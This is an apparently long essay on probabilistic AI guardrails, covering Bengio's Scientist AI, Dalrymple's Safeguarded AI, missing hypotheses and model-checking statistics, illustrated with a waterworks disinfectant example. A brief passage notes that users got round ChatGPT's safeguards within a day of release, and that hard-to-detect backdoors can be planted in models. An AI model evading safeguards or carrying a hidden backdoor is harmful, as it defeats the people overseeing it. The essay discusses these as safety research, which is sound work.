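This is the formula for the reserve again, with P(not A) in place of e. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

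Their evidence for P(not A) comes from past mistakes. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of them if all papers received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and journals never retract many flawed papers. A flaw can be in the calculations, in the model of the particular case, or in the underlying theory. The model failed in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The designers calculated carefully and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The waterworks guardrail's careful calculation also left out an important process.

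Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk from one exotic form of matter below 2 × 10^-9 per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. The safety case did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had run for five years. It treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although observers on any surviving planet would find that their planet had survived, however high the risk. Their corrected argument gave an upper limit of 10^-12 per year.

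Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the second term of the formula must be below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They see no basis for such a low figure without a further argument. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40, far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human argument.

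Using independent arguments can reduce the problem. The collider's 2008 safety analysis argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones probably couldn't shed their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The third argument matters only if the first two fail. A guardrail could likewise combine its estimate with a laboratory test or a chemist's review, provided the test or review doesn't depend on the same list of hypotheses.

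Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove it won't cause a disaster. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping the pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils, but a guardrail without C also has no serious mechanism for lead getting into the water, so it would treat the risks of the new and old disinfectants as cancelling out too. The town's long experience with the old disinfectant is a reason not to treat the two options alike.

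Past mistakes help in estimating e but hardly at all in estimating the unknown risk. Ord and colleagues write that "we really have very little idea" of the chance of disaster if the collider's safety argument is flawed. Their backward calculation may therefore be the most useful part for a guardrail. With e at 0.05, the guardrail could refuse the disinfectant until someone gives a reason to put the unknown risk below about 17 per cent, the level at which the total risk reaches the threshold. If the threshold were one in a million, as it might be for a major harm, the unknown risk would have to be below 0.002 per cent even if the represented risk were zero, and few actions could meet that standard.

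### How people estimate "all other problems"

If nobody can calculate e, people have to estimate it, and they tend to underestimate what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs listed reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a faulty fuel system, and ended with a branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

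People who saw the full tree of seven branches put about 8 per cent of failures under "all other problems". Other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing, so the causes in those branches belonged under "all other problems".

| Branches removed | "All other problems" should be | People's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
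| Battery, fuel system, engine | 61% | 23% |

Experienced mechanics did better, but their estimate for the last branch still rose only about half as much as it should have. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, again describe people failing to transfer the full probability of the missing branches. They tested three possible reasons: missing causes don't come to mind, the categories are ambiguous, and people trust the tree they are given.

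An engineer who sees only A and B may make the same mistake. If the error were as large as in the first pruned tree, the engineer would reserve about 0.015 instead of the correct 0.05. With the correct unknown risk of 0.80, the disinfectant's total would still be about 0.014, and the guardrail would block it. An error of this size in e matters less than having no estimate of the unknown risk.

The experiments also suggest a partial remedy. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people gave the two parts more total weight than they had given the whole. An engineer might therefore reserve more probability for "something else" after splitting it into unlisted effects on the crust, the pumps and the bacteria. But the total would then depend partly on how many headings the engineer used, even though adding headings isn't evidence of greater danger.

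## Does supplying every human theory close the gap?

Guardrail designers could try to reduce the number of unstated hypotheses instead of reserving probability for them. In his February 2024 post, Bengio proposes that the AI read every theory people have written down, including the whole scientific literature, and weigh each one against the data.

Supplying every human theory would help where the sampler is weakest. The computer can correct the network about a missed hypothesis only if something other than the sampler supplies it, and a library of published theories could do that without waiting for an engineer to think of C. Theories that contradict the data, such as most conspiracy theories, would get a likelihood near zero and barely affect the prediction. Bengio concludes that "we could have missing modes, but only for theories that humans also miss". The AI would then predict any harm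 that a person would have predicted from a plausible human theory.

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues makes the more modest claim that reading all existing theories ensures the system hasn't neglected one that scientists have already proposed, but doesn't guarantee that it will find better ones. Even this depends on how the system uses the theories. A network trained on millions of them could still sample some too rarely, so the guardrail would be safer if it could also consult the list directly.

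### Theories that are cheap to cite

Bengio also argues that human theories would start with a higher prior than new ones. The simplicity prior favours short descriptions, and a known theory can be described very briefly by its place in the encyclopedia of human knowledge. For example, 27 bits are enough to pick out any paper in a library of 100 million. If a theory takes 1,000 bits to spell out from scratch, citing it instead saves 973 bits and multiplies its prior by 2^973.

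Supplying every human theory would make the credible set much more practical. If one citation were enough to specify the true hypothesis, 90 per cent assurance would require an α below about 7 × 10^-10, compared with 10^-31 for a hypothesis of 100 bits.

However, false theories in the library take no more bits to cite than true ones, so data are needed to tell them apart. A theory that nobody has published also takes more bits to describe, which gives it a lower prior. Suppose C were new and took 200 bits more to describe than A. The waterworks test described earlier gives an average of 0.74 bits of evidence for C when C is true, so the town would need about 270 tests to make up the difference. The disadvantage is smaller for new theories that build on known ones. A hypothesis that joins two published results needs 54 bits for the two citations, plus the bits needed to state the connection.

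### From a sentence to a hypothesis

The system can score a published theory only if it can express that theory in its own internal language. Bengio would therefore train it to prefer hypotheses that can be translated into natural language and back with as little error as possible. He would also want human theories to survive translation into the internal language and back. If "the crust dissolves" came back as "the crust wears slightly", an engineer would know that the system had stored B in place of C. Where people can't follow a whole theory, Bengio would settle for concepts they can understand.

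This check covers the wording, but a guardrail also has to calculate the probability of harm. A paper on corrosion might report that a certain disinfectant can destabilise lead deposits under some conditions. To use this finding, the system has to work out whether those conditions hold in this town, how probable the plant's records would be if they do, and how much lead would reach the taps. Even if a translation preserved every word of the paper, the system could still give C a harm probability of 0.004 instead of 0.80.

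The paper also doesn't mention the town. Hypothesis C is a claim about particular pipes, and the library contains only the general chemistry from which someone could derive it.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

Even a complete library of human theories contains only what people have already thought of. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the ones they accepted. He calls these theories unconceived alternatives. His article *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* requires that the evidence available at the time confirm the alternative well and that scientists later adopted it.

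The worry is much older than the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the nineteenth century that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for the known facts, and that there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Kyle Stanford's contribution was to look for historical cases.

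One of them is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, which he called pangenesis. In this theory, as Novick and Scholl describe it in *Presume It Not*, every cell of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the reproductive organs. Parents pass them on to their offspring, where they direct growth. This explained why children resemble their parents. Darwin also believed that a blacksmith's children could inherit his strong arms, and the theory explained this because gemmules from the arms would carry the change. It explained why ancestral traits reappear by supposing that some gemmules stay dormant for several generations.

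Darwin published pangenesis in 1868 as a "provisional hypothesis", but he was privately confident that it was true. He had missed a whole family of rival theories. In pangenesis, the parent's body produces the particles that shape the child's body. In the rival theories, which include modern genetics, parent and child are alike because both develop from the same inherited material, which the parent's body only carries. Darwin didn't recognise this as a serious alternative even when Francis Galton showed him a version of it.

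Bengio's remedy would have helped with only part of this failure. After Galton wrote down his theory, a system that read everything would have scored it alongside pangenesis, whatever Darwin thought of it. Before then, the system would have found only theories like Darwin's and would have had to invent the alternative itself.

### How far the historical argument reaches

Novick and Scholl agree that Darwin overlooked the alternative, but reply that most biologists never accepted pangenesis. Those biologists wanted evidence, beyond the theory's success in explaining heredity, that gemmules exist and can do what Darwin said. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that pangenesis surpassed all earlier attempts, but wrote of its elements that "not one of them can be admitted as proven". According to Novick and Scholl, later geneticists met this standard by tracing inherited differences first to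 chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

The town could apply the same standard to hypothesis A. Explaining the plant's records isn't enough, so someone should examine the crust and expose a piece of it to the new chemical. This would protect the town from false confidence in A even if nobody had thought of C. But the protection comes from delaying the action until someone has tested it, which adds no hypotheses to the list.

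In a review of the book, the philosopher Ioannis Votsis objects that three theories of heredity are too small a sample for conclusions about science in general. He also argues that these theories had little empirical support, and that Stanford's test for a genuine rival is too weak, because a theory can pass it when there is no evidence either way. The first objection means that nobody can use Stanford's cases to calculate how often a library lacks the theory that matters. The objection to the test has less force for a guardrail, because under the strict rule a rival can block an action even if it is too poorly supported to matter to someone who only wants to know which theory is true. For example, hypothesis C blocks the disinfectant even though it is only one-fourteenth as probable as A.

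Other philosophers reply that there are far more scientists now than in Darwin's time, and that they work in communities that may be less likely to overlook a serious alternative. Stanford, in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, answers that professional careers, peer review and large expensive projects have made unorthodox theories steadily harder to pursue. Both sides may be right. More scientists produce more theories for the system to read, but if they share the same training and incentives, their theories may have the same gaps.

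Another reply is that Stanford's cases concern fundamental theory, and a town can run its waterworks without knowing what matter is made of. Stanford himself thinks the problem is worst for things too small, slow or distant for people to perceive. He concludes that people should treat fundamental theories as useful instruments without believing they are true, so people can still rely on their practical predictions. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* goes further and denies that history gives evidence of plausible missing theories in any particular field. But it accepts that defenders of a theory need some evidence that such alternatives are unlikely to exist.

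That burden falls on the guardrail too, because it has to judge actions that nobody has tried. According to the encyclopedia entry, two theories can be equally supported by all the evidence so far and still make different predictions about untested cases, such as a new disinfectant. Practical accidents are therefore a better test of Bengio's remedy than theories of heredity are.

### Was the warning already in print?

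The waterworks example resembles a real accident. In November 2000, Washington's water supplier switched from free chlorine to chloramine to reduce harmful by-products of chlorine. Free chlorine is a strong oxidant, and over the years it had helped form a layer of lead dioxide inside the city's lead pipes. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant. After the switch, the lead dioxide broke down into forms of lead that dissolve more easily, and lead entered the tap water. In 2003, the water in about two-thirds of some 6,000 tested homes exceeded the federal action level of 15 parts per billion.

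Part of the necessary knowledge was already in print. Marcel Pourbaix's atlas of electrochemical diagrams, published in the 1960s, shows that lead dioxide is stable in water only under strongly oxidising conditions. But the usual view was that other compounds, mainly carbonates, lined lead pipes. In 2001, the year after the switch, chemists at the US Environmental Protection Agency drew attention to the role of lead dioxide.

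A system that had read everything by November 2000 could have worked out that a weaker oxidant would destabilise lead dioxide. It would have had little reason to think that Washington's pipes contained much lead dioxide, but it could still have proposed that they did, and a chemist could have checked by analysing the crust from a length of old pipe. The system would probably not have predicted the harm with confidence from reading alone, but a strict guardrail can block an action without a confident prediction of harm.

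The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which Ord and colleagues cite as a modelling failure, is a similar case. The bomb's designers treated lithium-7, which made up about 60 per cent of its lithium, as inert. But a fast neutron can split a lithium-7 nucleus into helium and tritium and leave a neutron free, and the tritium fuels more fusion.

The masses of the nuclei determine whether this reaction is possible. The products weigh slightly more than the lithium, so the neutron has to supply the difference, about 2.5 million electronvolts. Neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion carry about 14 million. Physicists had published accurate enough masses by the late 1930s. But the masses don't show how often the reaction happens, which someone has to measure. So a system that had read the open literature could have raised the possibility but could not have predicted how much the reaction would add to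 the yield. Under the strict rule, a plausible hypothesis that the rate was high would have been enough to stop the test until someone measured the rate.

In both accidents, the danger followed from combining several facts, and no single published theory stated it. Bengio's assurance is strongest for harm that someone could predict from one existing theory. Combinations have short descriptions, so their priors can be reasonably high, but there are too many to check. A library of 100 million papers contains about 5 × 10^15 pairs. A system that scored a billion combinations a second would finish the pairs in about two months but need about five million years for the groups of three. The sampler therefore has to choose which combinations to try, and it can miss the dangerous one just as it missed C.

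### A hypothesis that people had missed

A machine can sometimes find the right combination when people have not. In 2000, the US government adopted a standard for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a website or software is genuine. The standard includes elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects generated from numbers called "seeds". The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) repeats the best available story, that the NSA's Jerry Solinas made the seeds from a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People following this story searched for years and never found the phrase.

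In October 2026, an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the real origin of the seeds in less than half an hour. According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), the NSA started an ordinary random number generator from the clock, took its output 20 bytes at a time, and tried each sequence as a seed until one gave a valid curve. The seed for the curve P-256 was the 1,842nd sequence from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds.

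This supports Bengio's view that new theories can be short when they build on known concepts. The explanation was new, but it combined a standard random number generator, the time of day and the published rules for testing curves. The result also suggests that human theories can hinder the search for new ones. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the Anthropic employee who set the problem didn't mention the joke phrase. The model may have known the story from its training data, so the omission may have made no difference. Still, a sampler trained on many repetitions of one popular explanation could mostly draw versions of it. A trained network might give a theory extra weight for being repeated, which the exact posterior wouldn't do.

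The case is weaker evidence about harm because its explanation was easy to confirm. A wrong explanation would almost certainly have failed to reproduce the seeds. If the seeds had nothing to do with the clock, someone who tried 10,000 sequences for every second of 1997 and 1998 would have about a 4 × 10^-37 chance of matching a particular seed by luck. The town has no comparable way to confirm C from its old records, which fit A better.

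The discovery also made harm look less likely. Some people had suspected that the NSA chose the seeds to produce curves it could break. Valsorda explains that one proposed way of doing this required 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, while picking a convenient moment in those two years would have given the agency barely 30. The model had found a harmless explanation for seeds that people already suspected, but a guardrail needs to find a harmful explanation for something that looks fine.

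And in this case people knew an explanation was missing. The unexplained seeds had been in a published standard since 2000, and there was a bounty for explaining them. Nobody at the waterworks is looking for C, because A and B already explain the records.

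## Can a search for hypotheses that predict harm find what sampling missed?

A guardrail could search for a dangerous hypothesis even when harmless ones already explain the records. It would assume that the action has caused harm and work back to possible causes. Bengio proposed this in February 2024 and compared it to a person hesitating when a plausible disaster comes to mind. At the waterworks, the guardrail would assume that lead has reached the taps after the switch to the new disinfectant, then search for hypotheses that explain it.

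### Sampling on the assumption of harm

The harm search draws each hypothesis with probability

P(h | harm, a, c, D) = P(h | D) × P(harm | h, a, c) / P(harm | a, c, D)

where a is the proposed action and c the context. The numerator is the hypothesis's posterior multiplied by its harm probability. The denominator is the average harm probability, which is the same for every hypothesis. Alarming hypotheses therefore turn up more often than in ordinary sampling.

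Suppose the plant wants to line its water tanks with a new sealant. One hypothesis has a posterior of 0.001 and a harm probability of 0.9, while each of the others has a harm probability of 0.0001. The harm search draws hypotheses in proportion to posterior times harm probability. That product is 0.0009 for the first hypothesis and about 0.0001 for the others combined, so the search draws the first hypothesis about 9 times in 10, compared with 1 in 1,000 for an ordinary sampler. An ordinary sampler would need about 3,000 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, while the harm search has a 99 per cent chance of finding it in two.

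These draws don't show how likely the harm is. If every harm probability were a thousand times lower, the alarming hypothesis would still make up nine draws in ten. Bengio therefore also checks whether the product exceeds a threshold. The product for the sealant is 0.0009, so the action passes this test at a threshold of 0.01, although the strict rule could still block it. The harm search is most useful for the strict rule, because that rule can depend on a single improbable hypothesis.

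Engineers use a similar method, importance sampling, to estimate the probability of rare accidents. They deliberately simulate dangerous cases more often than they would occur, then give each one less weight to correct for this. Ordinary sampling needs about 81,000 draws to estimate the sealant's average risk with a standard error of 10 per cent, but about 64 are enough if half the draws are of the alarming hypothesis.

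The gain in practice depends on the problem. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) reports that evaluating a driving system on a simulated highway was 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary random sampling. In aviation, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm steers a simulator towards the most probable path to a failure. They used it to find near mid-air collisions that a prototype collision-avoidance system failed to prevent. Both methods can find a surprising combination of events, but not a cause that the simulator leaves out. For example, they can't find a crash caused by ice if the flight simulator doesn't model ice.

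### A weight of zero stays zero

The waterworks sampler has the same limitation. It never draws hypothesis C, so multiplying by a harm probability of 0.80 still gives zero. If the sampler drew C once in a billion times, assuming that harm occurs would raise the rate to about once in 2.2 million, still too rare to help. The harm search therefore misses the same modes as the network, as Bengio acknowledges.

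A separate network could learn to sample hypotheses in proportion to prior times likelihood times harm probability. C has 96 per cent of the total under this score, compared with 5 per cent under prior times likelihood alone, so training would raise C's probability much further once C appeared in its training samples. But if the network trained only on its own draws of A and B, its loss could again be zero even though it had missed C.

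Something else therefore has to propose C. The computer can then score C and give it the correct posterior of 0.05. If other hypotheses are still missing, the true total is higher, so the true posterior of C is lower than the computed one. This error is cautious because it overstates the probability of any harm-predicting hypothesis the search finds.

### Where new hypotheses could come from

Bengio suggests training the sampler partly on draws from a more exploratory generator (off-policy training). This works because the GFlowNet's training condition must hold for every hypothesis, whatever its source. It is also safer than exploration by a robot, because the generator only produces hypotheses. If one training draw in ten came from a generator that produces C once in 1,000 draws, a training run of a million draws would include C about 100 times, and training would raise C's probability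 each time.

The hard part is building a generator that produces C at all. Malek and colleagues trained a second GFlowNet to find objects on which the first had a high loss. On one sequence-generation task, this found more than 40 times as many distinct modes. But the second network can measure the loss on C only after producing C, so the method should work best when poorly learned hypotheses lie close to ones the network has already visited.

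In the 2024 oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low temperature, or lowering the temperature gradually. A temperature of T raises every score to the power of 1/T. Low temperatures help find C only if the score includes harm. If the score is the exact posterior alone, a temperature of 0.5 would cut C's share of the draws from 5 per cent to less than half a per cent, while a temperature of 2 would raise it to 14 per cent. If the score is the posterior multiplied by the harm probability, a temperature of 0.5 gives C 99.9 per cent of the draws.

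If a sampler almost never draws hypothesis C, raising its temperature makes C more likely, but it also makes many worthless hypotheses more likely. Suppose the sampler gives C a probability of 10^-9 and gives each of a million worthless hypotheses a probability of 10^-15. At a temperature of 10, C comes up about four times in a million draws, and nearly all the other draws are worthless hypotheses.

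Extra search at run time has the advantage of concentrating on one action. The guardrail only needs new hypotheses about what this chemical might do to these pipes. It could start from B, change it a little at a time, and keep the changes that make it predict more harm without making it too improbable. The search might reach C through a series of hypotheses that predict heavier and heavier wear. But if the plant's records rule out every hypothesis between B and C, the search stops at B.

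A language model might make the jump in one step if someone told it that lead has appeared in the tap water since the switch and asked what went wrong. Its answer could be one of the partial stories for which Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds on harm. Suppose C came in 100 versions, each with a different dissolving speed and a posterior of 0.0005. With a cut-off of 0.01, no single version would count as plausible, but the story "the crust dissolves", which covers all 100, would have a posterior of 0.05.

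The model also needs the right training target. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper on Scientist AI proposes sampling short explanations that "reduce the uncertainty in the statement to be explained". For the statement that lead will reach the taps, the exact posterior leaves about 0.25 bits of uncertainty. Assuming A is true reduces this to 0.01 bits, while assuming C is true increases it to 0.72. The search would therefore favour A, the reassuring explanation, so a search for harm needs a different target. Even then, the model might repeat itself, as the models that Chen and colleagues tested did.

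### What a failed search proves

If the search finds C, the guardrail can block the disinfectant and show people why. If it finds nothing, either no hypothesis predicts harm or the search has missed one. Bengio hopes for heuristics so good that a failed search "inspires confidence that none exist".

How much a failed search should reassure engineers depends on how often the search finds a missing hypothesis when there is one. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a plausible hypothesis predicting harm is missing. If the search would find such a hypothesis nine times out of ten, a failed search reduces that chance to about 0.5 per cent. If the search would succeed only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 4.5 per cent. Engineers could estimate the success rate by removing hypotheses about known hazards from the system and counting how many the search recovers, but the hazards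 people already know about may be the easiest to find.

Tests of AI models have the same weakness. In *Safeguarded AI*, his plan for a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) argues that a test can prove a model has a safety problem, but that finding none gives "very little confidence" that none will emerge. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

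Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of checking an AI system from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10.

| Level | Method | What follows if it finds no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ad hoc, standard or randomised tests | The system passed these tests |
| 4–5 | Automated search that adapts to the system's responses or internal states | This search found no failure |
| 6–7 | Search that would cover every case in unlimited time | Nothing definite after a limited time |
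| 8 | Search with a known rate of coverage | How much remains unchecked |
| 9–10 | Proof of an upper limit on the probability of failure | The risk is below the limit if the model of the world is right |

They argue that strong guarantees require at least level 8. Most of the searches described above would be at level 4 or 5. An exploratory generator that gives every hypothesis some chance would reach level 6, but that level relies on unlimited time, which the town doesn't have.

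### Proof by branch and bound

Bengio would prefer a mathematical proof that no plausible hypothesis predicts harm. He credits Dalrymple with the idea of having a neural network produce one, for example as a branch-and-bound certificate. Branch and bound divides all the hypotheses into groups and calculates an upper limit for each group. For any hypothesis in a group G,

posterior × harm probability ≤ P(G) × L(G) × H(G) / S

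where P(G) is the group's total prior, L(G) and H(G) are upper limits on the likelihood and harm probability of its members, and S is the total of prior times likelihood for the hypotheses found so far. If the result is below the threshold, the computer can discard the whole group without examining its members. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again.

At the waterworks, S is 4.75. One group could contain every hypothesis under which at least half the crust survives, including A and B. Its prior is 0.75, its highest likelihood is 7 and its highest harm probability is 0.004, so the limit is 0.0044 and the computer discards the group. The other group, under which more than half the crust disappears, has a prior of 0.25. Suppose the computer can prove that no likelihood in this group exceeds 2, but can't rule out a harm probability of 1. The limit is then 0.105, so the computer can't discard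 the group.

The guardrail blocks the disinfectant even though nobody has thought of C, because the proof fails. This is a major advantage of requiring a proof. If the guardrail relied on a heuristic search that overlooked C, it would approve the action.

Useful limits are very hard to find when the hypotheses can be any computer program. Suppose the best explanation so far is a 100-bit program that gives the records a probability of 2^-1000. All programs that begin with the same n bits have a combined prior of about 2^-n. One of them might fit the records perfectly and predict disaster, so without further analysis only the prior can lower the group's limit. The limit falls below 0.01 when n reaches 1,107, and there are 2^1107 groups at that length.

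Dalrymple therefore planned to use more restricted models. AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and people would review every change. Another AI would search for a proof that the risk is acceptable, and a simple, verified program would check the proof. He lists several kinds of proof, including branch and bound. A safety requirement could be, for example, that the AI has less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

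The proof's reliability depends on the model's accuracy. If the model contains only A and B, a valid proof shows that the risk is at most 0.004. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for errors in the model. For example, if it has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over 100 steps holds with a probability of about 90 per cent. For people and other complex systems, they suggest that the model specify a set of possible behaviours and the proof cover all of them. The waterworks model could let a new chemical remove any amount of crust, and the proof would then fail until a test narrowed the range, but someone would have to know that the crust matters to include it in the model.

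### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted Dalrymple's plan in 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million. The programme's focus has since moved away from checking AI agents against models of the physical world.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI advanced faster than expected, and countries became less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks. ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to general tools for writing and checking proofs, and dropped a planned funding round for uses in physical systems. Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software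 and hardware are secure.

Software is a sensible place to start because a program's code largely determines what it can do, and there is no equivalent code for a town's pipes. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, water treatment and scientific models. For scientific models, she writes, this may mean "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". But a model of the waterworks could be fully consistent and still leave out C.

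### When the search finds too much

A search for explanations of harm will find one for almost any action. For example, a harmless pump replacement might have an average harm probability of 0.00001. Someone could extend hypothesis A by ten bits to say that this particular replacement will poison the water. The new hypothesis fits all the records and has a posterior of about 0.0007. If the search samples hypotheses on the assumption that harm occurs, about 99 per cent of its draws will be this one. The job still passes the product test, because 0.0007 is below 0.01, but it fails the strict rule if that rule's cut-off is below the posterior.

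In LawZero's 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues require every future event to follow a causal mechanism that also applies to some past event. This would exclude the crudest of these stories, such as a rule that makes pumps poisonous only from tomorrow. Hypothesis C could still qualify, because minerals have dissolved in water before.

The search is also unreliable when every hypothesis in the system gives harm a probability of almost zero. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that conditional probabilities become undefined when the assumed event has a probability of effectively zero, so training does not determine what the network should answer. They recommend caution in such cases. But a guardrail that blocked an action whenever this happened would block the actions that look safest.

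Even if each estimate of plausibility is unbiased, the highest of many tends to be too high. Suppose the search produces 100,000 hypotheses in which harm is certain, each with a true posterior of one in a million. The system's estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction (a standard deviation of one on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Any one hypothesis has about a 0.003 per cent chance of receiving an estimated posterior above 0.01. But there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the 100,000 does, and the guardrail would then block a harmless action.

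The remedy is to rescore the hypotheses the search finds, using an estimator the search can't influence. If the second estimate's errors are independent of the first's, a false hypothesis that passed the first time still has only a 0.003 per cent chance of passing the second. LawZero's separate estimator could do this, provided that training never rewards it for agreeing with the search and that the search can't keep adjusting a hypothesis until the estimator accepts it.

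A second estimate can also make the guardrail ignore a true warning. If the estimate of C's posterior were 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the product would be 0.0004 and the guardrail would approve the disinfectant. Calculating the prior and likelihood exactly would avoid this error, but that requires a precise hypothesis. "The crust dissolves" doesn't yet give a probability for anything in the plant's records.

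## Can data show that a hypothesis is missing?

A search for harmful hypotheses helps only if it finds C. A statistical check can work without C, because it compares observations from the plant with the predictions of the hypotheses the guardrail already has. If the observations would be very improbable under all of those hypotheses, people learn that a hypothesis is missing, but not which one.

The posterior doesn't show that a hypothesis is missing, since it only divides probability among the hypotheses on the list. In the earlier example, half of the 50 pipe inspections found loose crust, and the posterior settled on B, which predicts loose crust in a fifth of inspections. But if B were true, the chance of finding loose crust in 25 or more of the 50 would be about two in a million. This calculation, which doesn't involve C, shows that B is almost certainly wrong even though its posterior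 probability is close to 1.

### Comparing predictions with observations

Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, restated an argument he had published two years earlier, that science needs two kinds of inference. Estimation finds the values that fit best if the model is right, and criticism tests whether the model is adequate. In the notation used here, he split the joint probability of a hypothesis and the data into two factors:

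P(h, D) = P(h | D) × P(D)

The first factor is the posterior. It is all that estimation needs, but Box wrote that it "can supply no information about the adequacy of the model". The second factor is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. This is Z, the sum that a real guardrail can't calculate. Box's check finds the probability, under the model, of data at least as improbable as the observed data.

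In one of his examples, the model's prior puts the expected success rate at about 20 per cent and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. Ten new trials then produce three successes. Under the model, the probability of a result at least as improbable as this one is about 0.49, so this result gives no reason to doubt the model. With eight successes, the probability would have been about 0.001. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, concluded from this kind of reasoning that people should use the posterior only after such checks have failed to discredit the model.

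Box's check tests the prior along with the rest of the model. *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) describes a version that compares the data with the fitted model's predictions. *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) develops this into a general method, the posterior predictive check.

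An engineer first chooses a statistic T, a number that summarises the data, such as the largest reading. The computer draws a hypothesis from the posterior, simulates a new set of data from it, calculates T for the simulated set, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data:

p = P(T(simulated data) ≥ T(D) | D)

Suppose the fitted model predicts that 20 lead readings, converted to a standard scale, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest reading is 4.5. Under the model, a single reading has a probability of about 0.0000034 of being at least that high, so the largest of 20 has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.0000034)^20, or about 0.00007. Either something very unusual has happened or the model is wrong.

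This check doesn't require a better model. Gelman and colleagues describe a brain scan that recorded gamma-ray counts in 22,464 bins. A standard measure of misfit was about 30,000, but if the model were correct, it would almost never exceed 23,000. They considered this enough to reject the model without an alternative, comparing the decision to a consumer refusing a defective product even though the shop has no other.

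### Using the data twice

Posterior predictive checks tend to be too lenient because the posterior has already moved towards the data. Data simulated from it therefore resemble the real data even if the model is wrong. *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (Gelman, 2013) gives an extreme case. The prior for an unknown average has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and a single reading comes out at 500. Before the reading, the model gave a probability of about 3 in 10 million to anything that high. Afterwards, the posterior centres on 500 and the p-value is 0.486, which gives no sign of a problem.

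Gelman defends this p-value because the fitted model describes the reading well and the prior hardly affects its predictions. He adds that a poor prior would matter to someone comparing the probabilities of whole models. A guardrail makes that comparison when it weighs A against B by how well each predicted the records in advance, so the figure of 3 in 10 million is more useful for a guardrail.

Box's check has the opposite fault, because a deliberately vague prior can trigger it. Gelman and colleagues imagine 100 readings with an average of 5.1 and a maximum of 8.1. The fitted model predicts a maximum at least that high about 15 per cent of the time. But if the prior allows any average between −100,000 and 100,000, Box's check flags the readings as a serious anomaly because they are so close to zero.

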